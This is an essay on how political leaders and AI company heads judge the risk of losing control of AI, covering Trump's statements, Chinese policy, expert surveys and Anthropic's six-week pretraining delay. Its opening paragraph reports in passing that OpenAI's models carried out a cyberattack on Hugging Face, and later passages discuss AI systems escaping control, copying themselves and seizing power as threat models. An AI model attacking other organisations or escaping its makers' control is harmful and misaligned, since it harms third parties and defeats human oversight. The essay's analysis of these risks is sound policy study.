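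Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country had one. This was two months after OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

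By November Trump sounded milder. Asked on *60 Minutes* whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He added "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

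Trump may not have changed his mind. He had allowed for guardrails the day before the "hoax" posts. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A person can also call the risk of human extinction a hoax and still think that AI brings manageable risks, such as hacking and fraud.

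The government's decisions are better evidence of what it takes seriously than its statements are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes these controls as a licensing system in practice. The government had kept powerful models off the market three months before Trump called the danger a hoax.

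Fifteen days after the posts, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

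None of this shows that Trump fears losing control of AI. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology out of foreign hands, and a president gives up very little with a voluntary review. The simplest reading is that he believes people can misuse AI, does not believe AI could escape its makers' control, and trusts himself to deal with whatever comes up. If AI could in fact escape that control, his disbelief would be a case of risk misperception.

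He may also have been posting for effect, and he might have mocked his critics even if he privately took the danger seriously. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as recasting the safety debate in starkly personal terms, and he was answering company heads who had publicly pressed him to regulate them.

### What Chinese leaders have said and required

Trump also told *60 Minutes* that China had no such restrictions, which is wrong. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots and similar services to the public. But the rules mostly concern the content these services produce, and they exempt research that a company keeps to itself. A Chinese company could therefore lose control of a system during testing without breaking the rules.

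Chinese officials have described the danger more soberly than Trump has. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that mentions AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans, roughly the scenario Trump called a hoax. But the framework is not binding, and outsiders cannot tell whether Xi gives that passage any thought.

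Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, told PBS that the American and Chinese governments held a first session on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

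Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account included a call to keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

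Endorsing human control does not slow anyone down, and a limit that did would be hard to police. Sullivan pointed out that governments can count missiles and check compliance through inspections and overflights, but that an AI system's capability is much harder to determine. So each leader would have to guess whether the other was holding back.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence before the United States. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or behave in public as though it is in such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for dominance. Some of them probably believe it, while others,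 including technology companies that lobby on the subject, stand to gain from policies that assume it.

Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be an odd way to pursue a monopoly.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Companies' ambitions are not national policy in either China or the United States. China is also close enough to race if its leaders wanted to. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Trump told Axios (2026) in June that the Chinese were "just about as quick as we are", and then that the United States was beating them on AI.

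Most of Rendall and colleagues' evidence is public, which is its weak point. A closed government could hide a decision to race, though the data centres would be harder to hide. Their evidence about the United States is also mixed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. But the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country would hardly do if it thought it was in a race for survival.

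Some people doubt that anyone could win the AI race. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer remarks that nobody really won the electricity race. If AI turns out like electricity, coming second does little harm and the prize in the formal models is small. But a leader's choice depends on the prize that the leader expects, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that such talk could lead China to start racing even if it is not doing so now.

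### Experts a leader can choose from

Leaders can find a respectable estimate of the danger from AI at almost any level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe within five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

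With practical safeguards in place, dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%, while competition fell to 10% or below. The experts apparently thought competition was one of the easier problems to fix.

The 21.5% figure includes people misusing AI as well as systems going wrong, so it is not the chance of losing control of AI. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005 without endangering any other country. The figure therefore covers many disasters that a rival would easily survive. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a summary of beliefs, not a measured frequency. Their range of 16.9% to 26.4% is the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts' estimates may lie far outside it.

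Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of its kind. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

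Other experts are much less worried. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) gave about 0.4%.

Which expert a leader believes matters mainly when the rival would wait. In the extended version of Tan's model, with the same costs as before, a leader who believes the risk is 1% needs a prize of about 6 to go ahead if the rival would wait, and one who believes it is 10% needs about 17. If the rival is certain to go ahead, both need a prize of between 5 and 6.

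No one has withheld warnings from a leader who picks the reassuring expert, so better reporting from subordinates would not help. This kind of disbelief may be harder to correct than Khrushchev's or Mao's ignorance of what their officials knew. Fearon, for example, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and a leader could reasonably make the same argument. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine, for instance.

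### Disbelief, war and accidents

States have sometimes started preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would do so over AI, besides leaders' disbelief in superintelligence. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over activity that looks harmless.

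But the same disbelief would lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. If scientists persuade a government that superintelligence is coming, that government may take more care with its own programme, but it may also become more afraid of its rival's.

A leader can believe that AI will be enormously powerful without believing that it could escape, so the argument must treat the two beliefs separately. The table extends Rendall and colleagues' reasoning to leaders who hold only the first belief.

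| What the leader believes about superintelligence | Reason to attack a rival's programme | Reason for care at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is science fiction | Little | Little |
| It would bring decisive power and stay under control | Strong | Little |
| It would bring decisive power but might escape | Strong, especially if the rival looks careless | Strong, unless the rival is certain to go ahead |

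The middle row is the worst of the three because it combines fear of a rival with confidence in one's own engineers. Trump's public statements put him closer to that row than to the top one. He denies that AI could take over, but he also says that whoever wins AI wins. He may only mean that the winner will sell more software, in which case he has no reason to attack anyone. If he means more than that, he could have a reason to attack a rival even though he doesn't believe AI could take over.

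A warning about losing control also has a different effect from a warning about a rival's coming power. Officials who want a leader to be careful could stress that a system might escape, and say less about the victory it would bring if it stayed under control. But the leader would soon connect the two, because a system that could overpower its makers could presumably overpower an enemy too.

### Company heads

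The heads of a few companies, not presidents, decide when to train a new AI model and how long to test it. Several of them have said for years that the technology could be catastrophic.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and registered his own AI company the same month. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

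This looks like risk acceptance. The usual justification is that somebody less careful would otherwise build it. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This is the saviour premium from Tan's model, combined with an assumption that the rival is certain to go ahead. Amodei makes a similar argument about governments. He wrote in September that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, though he added that building it too fast was reckless.

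Amodei does not see himself as accepting a large risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely. If he is wrong about what those choices can achieve, he is underestimating the danger rather than knowingly accepting it.

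Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that he is not. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy itself. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example of good practice that other companies then copy. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is at the front, and that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and that its rivals copy the racing too.

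Company heads are not elected, but most can lose their jobs. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so nobody can remove him, which would make him a boss in Weeks's terms.

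Employees are probably the audience that matters most, since a company cannot easily replace them. Their influence does not always favour caution. OpenAI's staff rescued a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, when many of them were hoping to sell valuable shares. In 2026 some employees did push for caution. An Anthropic employee resigned over safety a few days before Amodei's first essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

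None of these companies can lose more than it owns, so if an accident does damage worth ten times a company's value, the owners bear at most a tenth of it and other people bear the rest. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he does not think liability is enough. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but thought users and the general public were the most exposed to them.

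### How far anyone has slowed down

Other company heads soon supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman and Musk were among those who asked for more government oversight. Trump responded by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The company heads may not have expected regulation to do so. Strict rules can protect established companies from new competitors, and frightening claims about a product also imply that it is powerful. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation to suit itself.

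Delaying a model is more convincing evidence that a developer takes AI risk seriously than publishing an essay, because a delay costs the company money. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect it against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

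Lifland's group estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic may lose a good deal of ground to its competitors over six weeks while its researchers continue to make progress.

A smaller change in how Anthropic uses its models could have a larger effect. Anthropic uses each new model to help build the next one, and it has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model this way. Lifland's group estimates that if this practice lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the two milestones by about two months and by three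 and a half to five months, respectively. These delays are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic is acting alone. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a rule for all companies would, and that company slows down for years, not six weeks. Amodei opposes a full pause because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

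Amodei and Lifland both think AI could be catastrophic, and both would rather not lose to China. They disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether China might agree to stop. In refusing to pause, Amodei largely takes China's response as given, while Lifland's plan is a way to find out how China would respond.

### Regime type or position in the race

Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether senior officials could still remove him, so calling China a personalist regime is a judgement, though a common one. If they can't, China's AI policy depends heavily on what one man believes, and few people could object if he ordered a race. Chinese scientists have warned in public about AI in general, but a Chinese company head could hardly publish an essay urging Xi to change course,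 as Amodei did when he disagreed with Trump.

Personal rule comes in degrees, so it may matter in the United States too. Trump presented his own strength and intelligence as the only guardrail AI needed. The Accord was an agreement between him and company heads rather than a law, and a president can abandon such a policy as quickly as he announced it. The Constitution bars him from another term, so voters can punish his party but not him.

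China's form of government also affects American decisions by creating distrust. Amodei's reason for not pausing is that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Even so, competitive position seems to explain more of the record. Trump's objection to guardrails, Altman's reason for founding OpenAI and Amodei's reason for not pausing all come down to a competitor who would go ahead. Zuckerberg cannot lose his job and Altman did briefly lose his, yet both kept building. If accountability were the main influence on company heads, they should have behaved more differently than they have. (Selection may account for part of the similarity. People who think the danger too great to continue tend to resign, and then they no longer run AI companies.)

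The record also doesn't fit a simple reading of the war studies. The elected leader called the danger a hoax, while officials under the more autocratic one included it in a safety framework. The countries' competitive positions could explain this difference, but position can be made to predict either stance. A country that is behind gives up little by talking about joint restraint, and the country ahead would give up more, which fits the record here. But in 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which was behind, refused, partly because the plan would have preserved the American lead while the Soviets built nothing.

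Only two states lead in AI, so differences between them could come from regime type, position, national history or their leaders' personalities. Much of what both leaders say is also meant for voters, investors or each other. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so we have not seen how either leader behaves once the danger is beyond dispute.

A change of leader would be more informative, provided the balance between the two countries stayed roughly the same. If policy then changed sharply, the person in charge must have mattered. The United States is due to have a new president in January 2029, but by then the balance may have shifted too far for a fair comparison.
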